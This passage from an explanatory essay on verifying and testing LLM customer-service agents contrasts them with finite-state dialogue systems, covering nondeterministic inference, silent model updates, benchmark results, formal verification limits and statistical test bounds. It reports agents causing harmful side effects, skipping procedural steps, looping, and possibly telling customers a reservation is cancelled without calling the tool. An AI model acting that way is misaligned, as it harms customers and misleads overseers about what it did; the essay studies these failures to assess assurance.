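One response is to reconstruct a graph from conversations with the agent. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that exchanges messages with an agent through its chat window. An LLM labels each of the agent's turns with an activity, such as requesting confirmation, and the tool draws an arrow from one activity to another whenever the second directly followed the first. For an airline agent from τ³-bench, which is in the same benchmark family as τ²-bench, the graph had 46 activities and 54 transitions.

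These figures count only what AgentEval observed before it reached its limit on conversations, and the next conversation might contain a 55th transition. Lin and colleagues needed a handwritten inventory of each agent's documented behaviour to find out how much the tool had missed. AgentEval's tests covered between 72% and 95% of the inventory, averaged over five repetitions for each of four agents. That is a good result for a tool with access only to the chat. But the inventory lists only intended behaviour, and an airline worried about wrongful cancellations mostly wants to know what else the agent might do.

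Covering a transition also proves less for a generative agent than for a finite-state system. In the table, one correct test of "yes" at Confirm1 shows that the transition works in every conversation. A generative agent's state includes the whole history, so a customer who says yes immediately and one who says yes after a long argument about fees are in different states, even if AgentEval gives both the same label. A correct test of one doesn't show that the agent will handle the other correctly.

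### The same output for the same input

The finite-state service gives two callers the same prompts if their words fall into the same sequence of input classes and the database returns the same results. An engineer can therefore investigate a complaint by replaying the call. With a generative agent, the replay may produce different replies because of random sampling, rounding differences on the server, or an unannounced change to the model.

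**Sampling.** The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*. The software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely. In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, that token's probability rises from 45% at *T* = 2 to 64% at *T* = 1 and 87% at *T* = 0.5. A temperature of 0 conventionally means always taking the most probable token.

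An agent generates its actions by the same process as its wording, so variation that is often harmless in wording can also change what the agent does. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that could respond to a refund dispute by looking up the order or by escalating the case. The two tool calls differ by a few tokens but lead to very different conversations.

Random draws can in principle be repeated, because a deterministic algorithm generates the random numbers and the same seed produces the same sequence. Companies that rent a model from a provider don't always get that control. According to a migration guide from Anthropic, Claude's developer, the company's interface rejects any non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. Microsoft also warns customers that replies can vary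 even when the seed and the reported system configuration stay the same.

Replies vary at temperature 0 because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that the order doesn't vary mainly because a graphics processor's cores finish their work at unpredictable times, although many people had assumed so. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on such a processor, gives exactly the same result every time.

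The variation comes from batching. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch affects how its kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, divide up long sums. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds after some optimisation, compared with 26 seconds for the normal version.

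Engineers have since worked hard to reduce that slowdown. SGLang, a widely used program for serving LLMs, soon added a deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), and its main open-source rival, vLLM, also adopted the approach. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a deterministic answer, throughput for all eleven fell by 56%. The paper's alternative generates tokens in the fast, variable way, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks and discards any that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

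*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. But in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that these kernels don't guarantee the same answer if the serving program still chooses between kernels according to the batch. With SGLang's standard settings, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their system fixes the choice of kernels in advance and takes 4–17% longer per token than normal serving, whereas the existing deterministic modes took up to ten times as long.

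Agents also have a related problem, even when the server handles one request at a time. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so servers save and reuse the intermediate results for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks with and without this reuse, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. For one small model, reuse changed what the agent did in 37.4% of episodes, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. The difference came from results the server had saved from earlier requests, which the customer can't see. On the study's single-turn mathematics problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

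An airline that runs its own servers can get repeatable output with moderate overhead. But this guarantee is weaker than the state machine's, which gives the same reply to everyone whose words fall into the same class. A deterministic LLM gives the same reply only when the entire context is identical, and "yes" and "yes please" are different contexts. The main benefit is that an engineer can replay a failed conversation exactly, and Gond and colleagues observe that companies mostly use deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

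**Silent updates.** Neither a seed nor a deterministic kernel helps if the provider replaces the model. With an ordinary software library, a company decides when to adopt a new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers of hosted models can update the weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address or version that customers use. For example, a provider might switch to a compressed version of the model to save money.

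*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model endpoints from 10 providers for changes every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities, which shift if someone alters the model. The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those checked. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might reasonably have expected to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details when the researchers asked about the changes.

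Most endpoints showed no change over that period, so an airline's endpoint might well stay the same. But *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that users have no guarantee of this, and *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are talking to. A finite-state service that the airline's client has approved can't change this way unless somebody edits the table.

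### Steps in a fixed order

The finite-state service can't cancel without a "yes" because it has no transition that allows it. In the generative version, the only safeguard is an instruction in the system prompt.

The exponential in the temperature formula is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step until the software discards the unlikely ones. Without that discarding, every sequence of tokens also has some probability, including an immediate call to cancel_reservation. The instruction to ask first makes that call much less likely. Discarding unlikely tokens may rule it out in a given context, but nobody can list the contexts in which it does.

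In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) classify about two thirds of the requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy as procedural, which includes getting consent, looking things up before acting, and doing things in the right order. They ran each of 50 airline tasks four times. GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on 46% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%. On the 26 tasks where the agent had to change something after completing the required steps, the figures were 19%, 23% and 50%. An agent can fail a task without skipping a step, so these results don't directly measure missing confirmations.

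*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer. It measured how often agents caused harmful side effects in 115 tasks, then instructed the agents to stop and ask before any change that affected an outside party or a target the user hadn't named.

| Model | Harmful side effects, before → after | Goals achieved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% → 5.2% | 95.7% → 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% → 12.2% | 93.9% → 80.0% |
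| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% → 7.0% | 97.4% → 84.3% |

The instruction clearly worked, although it made the agents less useful. For GPT-5.4, harmful changes affecting outside parties fell from 12.2% to zero. But finding none in 115 tasks doesn't guarantee that the model will never make one. These models are no longer the newest, and better ones will probably follow such instructions more reliably. That would lower the rate, but the instruction still wouldn't constrain the model the way a fixed transition constrains a finite-state system.

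### A certain end to the conversation

Every conversation with the finite-state service ends within six user turns because the table has no loops. The generative version has no such table. The model is prompted to transfer the user after three unclear answers, so it has to identify and count those answers from the transcript.

Agents sometimes fail to stop. *ClawsBench* (2026) analysed 7,224 runs by office-assistant agents built on six models and found degenerate loops among eight recurring patterns of bad behaviour. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents left to direct their own work, Claude Sonnet 4 read each file once, wrote that its understanding was complete and finished at turn 9. Under the same prompt, Mistral Small repeated its actions for all 50 turns the experiment allowed, and at turn 50 it reread a file it had first opened at turn 1. A customer-service agent has a clearer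 task than these agents did, and usually a customer who will give up if it keeps repeating itself.

This is probably the easiest of the seven guarantees to restore. Ordinary code outside the model can count the customer's turns and transfer the conversation to a person after the sixth. Benchmarks already use a similar limit. Kang and colleagues, for example, stopped each run after 200 steps.

The limit guarantees that the conversation ends, but not that the customer knows how it ended. In the table, when the system enters the state Cancelled, it cancels the reservation and sends the customer a message saying so, and neither can happen without the other. A generative agent produces the tool call and the message separately, so it can tell a customer that the reservation is cancelled without having called the tool. The customer may find out only when the airline charges for a missed flight.

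### Local edits with local effects

Suppose the airline decides that a third unclear answer at Confirm3 should lead to Unchanged instead of Handoff. Nine of the 25 conversations pass through Confirm3, so the engineer reruns only those nine tests, and the results of the other 16 remain valid. Edits to a finite-state service can also interact, as the Confirm and Restart features did in Turner's charity service, but an engineer who reran the old tests there got a definite answer.

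In a generative agent, the whole system prompt is part of the context for every token, so editing one sentence of the prompt can affect any reply or tool call.

Anthropic ran into this in April 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. The company added a system-prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 (InfoQ, 2026). The instruction didn't mention code, but combined with other changes to the prompt, it made the agent's code worse. Weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, even though Anthropic had far more testing resources than an airline would. Engineers found a 3% drop in quality only when they ran a broader set of tests during an investigation, and they removed the instruction four days after adding it.

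Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can have large effects. *Read and Ignore* tried two alternative wordings of its prompts, with ten runs for each combination of wording and scenario. A small Llama model produced a document in 30% to 100% of runs. In one scenario, the share of runs in which a small Qwen model replied that it needed an instruction was 60% under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under the other. Ten runs is a small sample and both models were weak, but chance is unlikely to explain a swing from 0% to 100%. Each model's broad patterns of behavior stayed the same across wordings, so some of what a tester learns from one wording applies to others.

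A small change to an agent's tools can do more damage than a large one. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested 67 changes to the tools of an agent based on the model Hunyuan-3-High, ranging from replacing one tool's description to removing a tool. Replacing a description, the smallest change, did the most damage. Adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered the success rate by only about five percentage points.

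Code around the model can also cause problems. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) traced a drop in one coding agent's quality to a release that changed how the program translated the model's tool-call requests. The tools still worked, so their integration tests could not detect the problem.

Replacing the model can change every reply at once. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Under one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's. The upgrade was an improvement overall, but it broke cases that used to work. A second, more detailed prompt led to much higher losses for nearly every family of models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version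 Updates* (2026) tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence could predict which cases an upgrade would break. No single signal worked across all six updates and six benchmarks.

A prompt written for the old model may also not suit the new one. Anthropic's migration guide recommends removing instructions to double-check work when moving to Claude Opus 5, because the model already does this and the instructions make it check too much. An airline that had added "check the fare rules carefully before cancelling" would have to decide whether that sentence still helped or now caused excessive checking. Either way, its earlier tests were run on a different system, so it has to run them all again.

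### Generated text, chosen actions and open input

The generative version of the airline's service differs from the table in three ways. A model writes the replies, a model chooses the actions, and customers can say whatever they like. A company can make any one of these design decisions without the others.

Call centres adopted open input first. Pieraccini and Huerta describe telephone systems from the late 1990s that greeted callers with an open question, used a statistical classifier to assign the answer to one of a fixed set of categories, and then followed an ordinary call flow. Masserini distinguishes between chatbots that use machine learning to select a predefined response and those that generate a new one. The medical triage assistant of Shaposhnikov and colleagues combines a fixed set of states with open input and some generated messages.

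The table below shows what happens to each guarantee if the airline makes just one of the changes. In the last column, a classifier maps the customer's words to the existing input classes.

| Guarantee | A model writes the replies | A model chooses the actions | Customers speak freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies readable in advance | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Specified response to every input class | Next step kept, wording lost | Lost | Kept |
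| Coverage with a known denominator | Kept for transitions | Lost | Kept for transitions |
| Same output for the same input | Lost for wording | Lost | Kept for classes, lost for words |
| Steps in a fixed order | Kept if the questions keep their meaning | Lost | Kept, apart from misclassified answers |
| Certain end | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Local effects of edits | Lost for wording | Lost | Lost for classification |

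Letting a model choose the actions weakens the guarantees most, even if every reply is prewritten and customers answer by pressing buttons. If the model can pick any of ten states after each of seven input classes, six turns allow up to (10 × 7)⁶ sequences, or about 118 billion. This number is finite, but the model's choice may depend on the whole sequence, so the engineer can't reduce the sequences to 17 arrows.

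When a model generates only the wording, the table still controls what happens, but the explicit-yes rule can fail because it depends on what the customer was asked. Suppose a model rewrites the prompt at Confirm1 as "Would you like to keep this reservation?" A customer says yes, and the machine moves to Cancelled as designed. The sequence of states is correct and the trace contains a "yes" before the cancellation, yet the customer has lost a reservation they asked to keep. A company that wants generated replies could avoid this by keeping the few prompts that authorise an action prewritten.

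### How much the old guarantees covered

Defenders of generative agents can reply that the finite-state guarantees were easy to provide because the service did so little. A machine that transferred every caller to a person would also never cancel a reservation without an explicit yes. The airline's table doesn't cover a customer who wants to cancel for only one of two passengers, or to know the refund before deciding. After three unclear answers that customer reaches Handoff, which counts as a success under the specification.

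Pieraccini and Huerta accept much of this. They argue that tightly scripted dialogue suits simple tasks that callers already understand, such as ordering a pizza or checking whether a flight is late. With the technology of the time, scripted dialogue completed more of these tasks than free conversation did. It failed at help desks because most callers didn't know whether their problem concerned hardware, software or networking, and a menu of every possible problem would have been too long. Chatbots still have this weakness, and Masserini lists having to repeat oneself or look for a human among users' common complaints.

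The guarantees also ended once a caller reached Handoff. From then on, whether the airline asked for confirmation depended on an employee following a script, and employees forget steps too. The airline could therefore guarantee only that the machine wouldn't cancel a reservation without an explicit yes. If a generative agent now handles the calls that used to go to a person, the fair comparison for those calls is with the employees' error rate, which the airline may never have measured.

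This is a strong argument for letting customers speak freely and a reasonable one for letting a model answer their questions, but a weaker one for letting the model decide when to cancel. A system can understand and answer a customer's question about a refund without being able to call cancel_reservation before the customer has said yes.

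## Is exhaustive verification of a generative agent impossible or only impractical?

An airline that lets a model decide when to cancel could, in principle, verify whether the model always gets an explicit yes first. A deployed LLM runs on a finite computer, and under a few assumptions it is a finite-state machine, like the cancellation table. But it has far too many states to search, and theoretical results make a shortcut that works for every model unlikely.

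### An LLM as a finite-state machine

A generative agent is a finite-state machine if the model's weights never change, its arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, it reads at most *K* tokens at a time, and the software always picks the most probable next token. The machine's states are the possible contexts and its inputs are the customer's messages, and there are finitely many of both. Each context leads to exactly one next token, which the software appends to form the next context, dropping the oldest token if the window is full. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) likewise treats any deterministic language model with a bounded input as equivalent to a finite automaton.

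The airline's rule is therefore decidable, meaning that some algorithm is certain to return the right answer eventually. Once the airline has defined what counts as a yes, the algorithm checks every reachable context for a call to cancel_reservation made without a yes.

A finite model can also represent random sampling. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show that an LLM is equivalent to a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. They wrote out the whole chain for a toy model with a two-token vocabulary and a context window of three tokens. They prompted the model with each of its 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts and recorded the probabilities in a 14 × 14 table. But sampling usually leaves a small probability of a cancellation without a yes, so an engineer would have to ask how likely that is rather than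 whether it can happen.

The argument also fails if the agent has unlimited memory. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model, to an external memory and had it simulate a universal Turing machine. Such a machine can run any program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever stop. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that models have the same power if they can write unlimited intermediate steps. An airline can avoid both problems by limiting conversation length and how much data the agent can store.

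### How many contexts there are

The toy model has only 14 contexts, but models of realistic size have far more. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10⁹⁶³² for GPT-3, a 2020 model with a window of about 2,000 tokens.

A cancellation dialogue uses only a small part of the context window. Suppose the customer writes six messages of 20 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000. A deterministic agent's replies are determined by the preceding messages, so they don't add to the count. The customer's 120 tokens therefore give (10⁵)¹²⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰ possible conversations.

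Most of these are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that the number of sensible contexts of *K* tokens grows as *T* × *b*ᴷ⁻¹, where *T* is the vocabulary size and *b* is the number of plausible next tokens. Even if *b* were only 2, the customer's 120 tokens would allow 10⁵ × 2¹¹⁹, or about 7 × 10⁴⁰, sensible conversations. The airline can't really leave out the gibberish either, because a guarantee has to cover customers who mistype, paste in other text or write nonsense on purpose.

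Model checkers that visit states one at a time can handle billions of states. The toolset that Turner and colleagues used had a limit of about 4.3 billion, and the benchmark in *Swarm Model Checking on the GPU* has more than 4 billion. Symbolic model checkers can handle far more because they store a whole set of states as one compact diagram. *Symbolic model checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) introduced a method for 10²⁰ states or more.

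For symbolic tools, the number of states matters less than how regular the system is. A 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, but one short rule describes all its transitions. In an LLM, the next token can depend on every earlier token through billions of weights, and nobody has found a comparably short description of that dependence.

Bounded model checking has a similar problem. It encodes whether a bad state is reachable within *n* steps as a single logical formula. Tripakis (2019) notes in *Bounded Model Checking* that solvers can handle formulas with thousands of variables or more, but a formula for an LLM would have to represent billions of multiplications for every token.

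### Could a better algorithm avoid the search?

Theorists have studied how well any verification algorithm could do, usually by asking whether some input makes a given network output "accept". The airline's rule fits this form, using a network that accepts a transcript exactly when it contains no "yes" and the agent's next action is a cancellation. The agent can break the rule if and only if this network accepts some transcript.

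*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the question for encoders, which are transformers (the type of network behind most LLMs) that read a text and classify it. It begins with encoders that allow inputs of any length, numbers of any precision, and hard attention, in which each position draws information only from the positions that score highest. The question is undecidable for these encoders, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for all of them.

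The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which the task is to decide whether tiles from a given set can fill a region, of whatever size, so that all neighbours match. No algorithm can solve every such puzzle. For each puzzle, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange construct an encoder that accepts only texts describing a correct solution, so an algorithm that could verify all encoders could solve all the puzzles. The result still holds if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

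Real LLMs use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, and it was unclear whether that would change the answer. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that the question is undecidable even for softmax transformers with two layers and no information about token order. These networks can count tokens and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

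The question becomes decidable if the input length or numerical precision is limited, but answering it can still take a great deal of computation. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers with masking, which can restrict each position to earlier tokens, as in the LLMs behind chatbots. A small network of this kind can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for *N* = 10. An equivalent finite automaton always exists, but it can be doubly exponentially larger than the network.

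Replacing transformers with state space models, which keep a running summary of the text, doesn't remove the difficulty. Alsmann and Lange (2025) found a similar pattern for these models in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*.

| Network | Limit | Decidable? | Worst-case cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, hard attention | None | No | – | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
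| Two-layer softmax transformer | None | No | – | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Encoder, hard attention | At most *n* tokens | Yes | NP-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Encoder | Fixed number of bits | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Masked transformer, attention to one position | Fixed number of bits | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| State space model | None | No | – | Alsmann and Lange |
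| State space model | At most *n* tokens | Yes | NP-complete | Alsmann and Lange |
| State space model (diagonal type) | Fixed number of bits | Yes | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but all known methods of finding one can take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably need exponential time in the worst case, and EXPSPACE-complete ones need exponential memory.

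### What the theorems mean for a deployed agent

None of these results proves that verifying a deployed agent is impossible. The undecidability proofs require inputs of unlimited length and numbers whose precision can grow with the input, and a deployed model has neither. The proofs also rule out only a fully automatic method that gives the right answer for every network in the class. An engineer verifying one model could still use a method that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that works only for that model.

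The complexity results cover bounded windows and fixed precision, but they describe worst cases. The networks in the proofs encode tiling puzzles or very large counters, which there is no reason to expect in an airline's agent. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode such counters, since these might take less computation to verify. Nobody knows whether trained LLMs are easier to verify than the worst cases.

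The theorems also concern networks that give one verdict on one text, whereas an agent generates many tokens and calls tools. This difference doesn't make verification easier for the airline, because it would have to verify the individual steps to verify a whole conversation.

The case that verification is impractical therefore rests mainly on the number of contexts and the lack of working tools. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that engineers have had practical tools for simpler feed-forward networks for about a decade, while transformers remain "largely out of reach". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers, and these study robustness (whether small changes to an input can change the output).

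In the NP-complete case, someone who finds a conversation in which the agent wrongly cancels can confirm the error by replaying the conversation once on a deterministic server. Proving that no such conversation exists may require an enormous search.

### Model-checking an LLM's decisions

Exhaustive verification is feasible when the model can receive only a short list of prompts. Schuurmans relied on this to prove that Flan-U-PaLM correctly simulated a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. One state ignores the symbol, so there are 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 at temperature 0 and checked each answer.

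Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that applies the idea to tasks involving chance. The user describes the task as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that researchers used for learned dialogue policies. For each state, beginning with the initial one, the tool:

1. writes a prompt describing the state;
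2. asks the LLM what to do and converts its answer into one of the allowed actions;
3. adds every state that the action could lead to, with its probability.

The search stops when it finds no new states. By then, the LLM's answers have determined every choice, which leaves a Markov chain. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the exact probability of a bad outcome.

Gross and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice without falling into a hole, and it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the other two, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome, with the number of reachable states in brackets. The last row shows results for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

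| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | No result in five hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

The LLMs often did badly, but they were weak models even in 2025, and the aim was to show that the method works. Mistral's perfect score for not falling in on Frozen Lake is misleading, because the model never got near the goal. It could reach only four states, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven, since the goal is at least six moves from the start.

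Running the LLMs took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Llama took about 11 minutes for the 691 states of the stock market.

### What a dialogue would have to give up

The tool queries the LLM once in each state and assumes it will always give the same answer there. Gross and colleagues therefore fixed the random seeds, but on many hosted services a fixed seed doesn't guarantee repeatable output. If the answers varied, the tool would need the probability of each action, which the software running the models didn't provide.

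Decisions also have to be memoryless, depending only on the current state. If the prompt included the history, two routes to the same square would produce two different prompts and perhaps two different decisions. Because the agent can slip back and forth on the ice, the number of possible routes is unlimited.

To meet these conditions, the airline would have to hide the conversation from the model. The prompt would contain only the current state and the input class, such as "Confirm1, not understood", and the model would choose the next state. There are 17 such combinations, so 17 queries would reveal every decision the model could make. But the engineer could then replace the model with a table of its answers. A customer's question about travel insurance would never reach the model, because another component would have reduced it to "not understood".

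The model could do more if the summary in its prompt also included, say, ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the ticket is refundable. Checking all 17 × 2¹⁰ = 17,408 possible prompts would take about five hours at one second each, roughly Llama's speed in the stock market task. That is practical, but some component has to extract the facts from what the customer wrote, and the proof assumes that it does so correctly. The airline would also have to keep the replies prewritten, or generate them from the summary alone so that someone could read them all in advance.

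### Automata extracted from recorded conversations

Engineers can also build a small state machine from records of what an agent has done. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each message or tool call to a label, such as the tool's name, and merges all the points in the traces that follow the same label. The resulting machine has one state per label plus a start state. For 12 public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states, and the one for τ²-bench's airline tasks had 18. They could follow nearly every step of traces that had not been used to build them.

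These machines are useful for identifying runs that are likely to fail. On the best dataset, a predictor based on them ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. A model checker could also search 18 states almost instantly, but it would prove something only about the extracted machine, and the agent may do things that the machine can't. A missing arrow means only that the transition wasn't in the traces or that the method removed it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that positive examples alone (records of what the agent did, without any examples of what it can't do) aren't enough to identify the automaton that generated the traces.

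The method is particularly unsuitable for proving the explicit-yes rule. It usually drops a transition that occurs only once in the data, even though that transition could be a wrongful cancellation. It labels ordinary messages by type, not content, so a customer's "yes" and "no" can look the same. A single machine also fitted the τ²-bench traces of four different LLMs, so it evidently leaves out much of what makes one agent more reliable than another.

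More data helps, but rare events need a great deal of it. Cho and colleagues show that, to see all *r* transitions with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ)

independent traces, where *p* is the smallest probability that any of the transitions appears in a trace. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 traces. If the rarest transition is a wrongful cancellation that happens in one conversation in 100,000, it gives about 693,000. The formula also assumes that future conversations will resemble the recorded ones, which may stop being true as soon as the provider updates the model.

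## How much assurance can testing give instead?

An engineer who can't search every possible conversation can still run many of them and count the failures to estimate how often the agent fails on a chosen mix of customers, requests and wordings. This estimate is weaker than a guarantee because it allows failures and only limits how common they are. Masserini lists this move from pass-or-fail verdicts to probabilities among the difficulties of testing conversational systems.

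### What a clean test run shows

Suppose the airline tests its cancellation agent in *n* conversations, and the agent never cancels without an explicit yes. Let *p* be the unknown probability that a random conversation contains a wrongful cancellation. If the conversations are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

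(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small.

If an agent makes no wrongful cancellations in 1,000 test conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of wrongful cancellation is about 0.3%. An agent that wrongly cancels in three conversations out of a thousand would still pass this test about one time in twenty. If the airline then handles a million conversations, the test result is compatible with about 3,000 wrongful cancellations, though the true number may be zero.

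Checking the finite-state service took only 25 conversations because no others were possible. If a generative agent handles 25 random conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 11%. GPT-5.4 made no harmful changes affecting outside parties in 115 tasks after researchers told it to ask first. Even if those tasks were a random sample of real work, the same limit on its rate of such changes would be about 2.6%.

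To bring the limit down to one wrongful cancellation in 100,000 conversations, the airline needs about 300,000 test conversations without a wrongful cancellation. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, continuously runs the airline tasks from Barres and colleagues' τ²-bench and reports an average cost of $0.39 per task for GPT-5.1. At that price, 300,000 conversations would cost about $117,000. A large airline could afford this once, but probably not after every edit to the prompt. If one of the *n* conversations fails, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

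### What the bound assumes

The formula applies only to independent conversations. Suppose the airline writes 50 test scenarios and runs each one 20 times, for a total of 1,000 conversations. If the agent reliably fails on certain kinds of request and reliably handles the rest, the repetitions add almost no information. The airline has effectively tested 50 cases, so the upper limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

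The test conversations also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose 2% of customers ask to cancel and then change their minds, and the agent cancels anyway for one in ten of them. This causes 2,000 mistaken cancellations per million conversations, but a test in which nobody changes their mind will find none of them.

Most large tests use an LLM to simulate the customer, because people are slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The simulators gave more information up front than people did and pushed back less often when the conversation went wrong. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it, so the task no longer tests whether the agent would ask. The simulators' most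 common way of breaking their instructions hardly affected the agent's score, so a good score doesn't show that the simulated customer followed its instructions.

Cooperative simulated customers probably make the agent look safer on the explicit-yes rule than it is, because the risky conversations are those in which the customer hesitates, objects or withdraws. The airline could instead check a random sample of real conversations after launch, which would give the right distribution, but any wrongful cancellations it found would already have affected customers.

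The bound also applies only to the system the airline tested. If somebody edits the system prompt or the provider silently updates the model, the old conversations are evidence about a different agent, and the count restarts from zero.

Finally, the limit assumes that a judge correctly decides whether each conversation broke the rule. If the judge notices only a fraction *s* of the violations, the limit becomes 3/(*sn*). Engineers often use another LLM as the judge. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, an LLM judge caught on average 74 of the 89 faults that the researchers had written into transcripts, or about 83%. At that rate, the limit after 1,000 clean verdicts is about 3,600 failures per million instead of 3,000, a fairly small loss. But *s* varies with the kind of fault. If a fault leaves no sign in the transcript, *s* is zero for a judge that reads only the transcript, and no number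 of clean verdicts sets a limit.

### The τ-bench family

The best-known tests of customer-service agents come from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. The original, τ-bench (2024), has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes in detail. In each task, an LLM plays a customer with hidden instructions, and the agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. τ²-bench (June 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer can also act, for instance by changing a setting on a phone. τ³-bench (March 2026) added voice conversations and a banking domain, and Sierra corrected many of the older tasks in the same release.

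A program scores each conversation. Each task comes with a list of correct tool calls, which the program runs on a fresh copy of the database after the conversation ends. It then compares the result with the database the agent left behind. In the airline tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for certain strings, such as the amount of a refund. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

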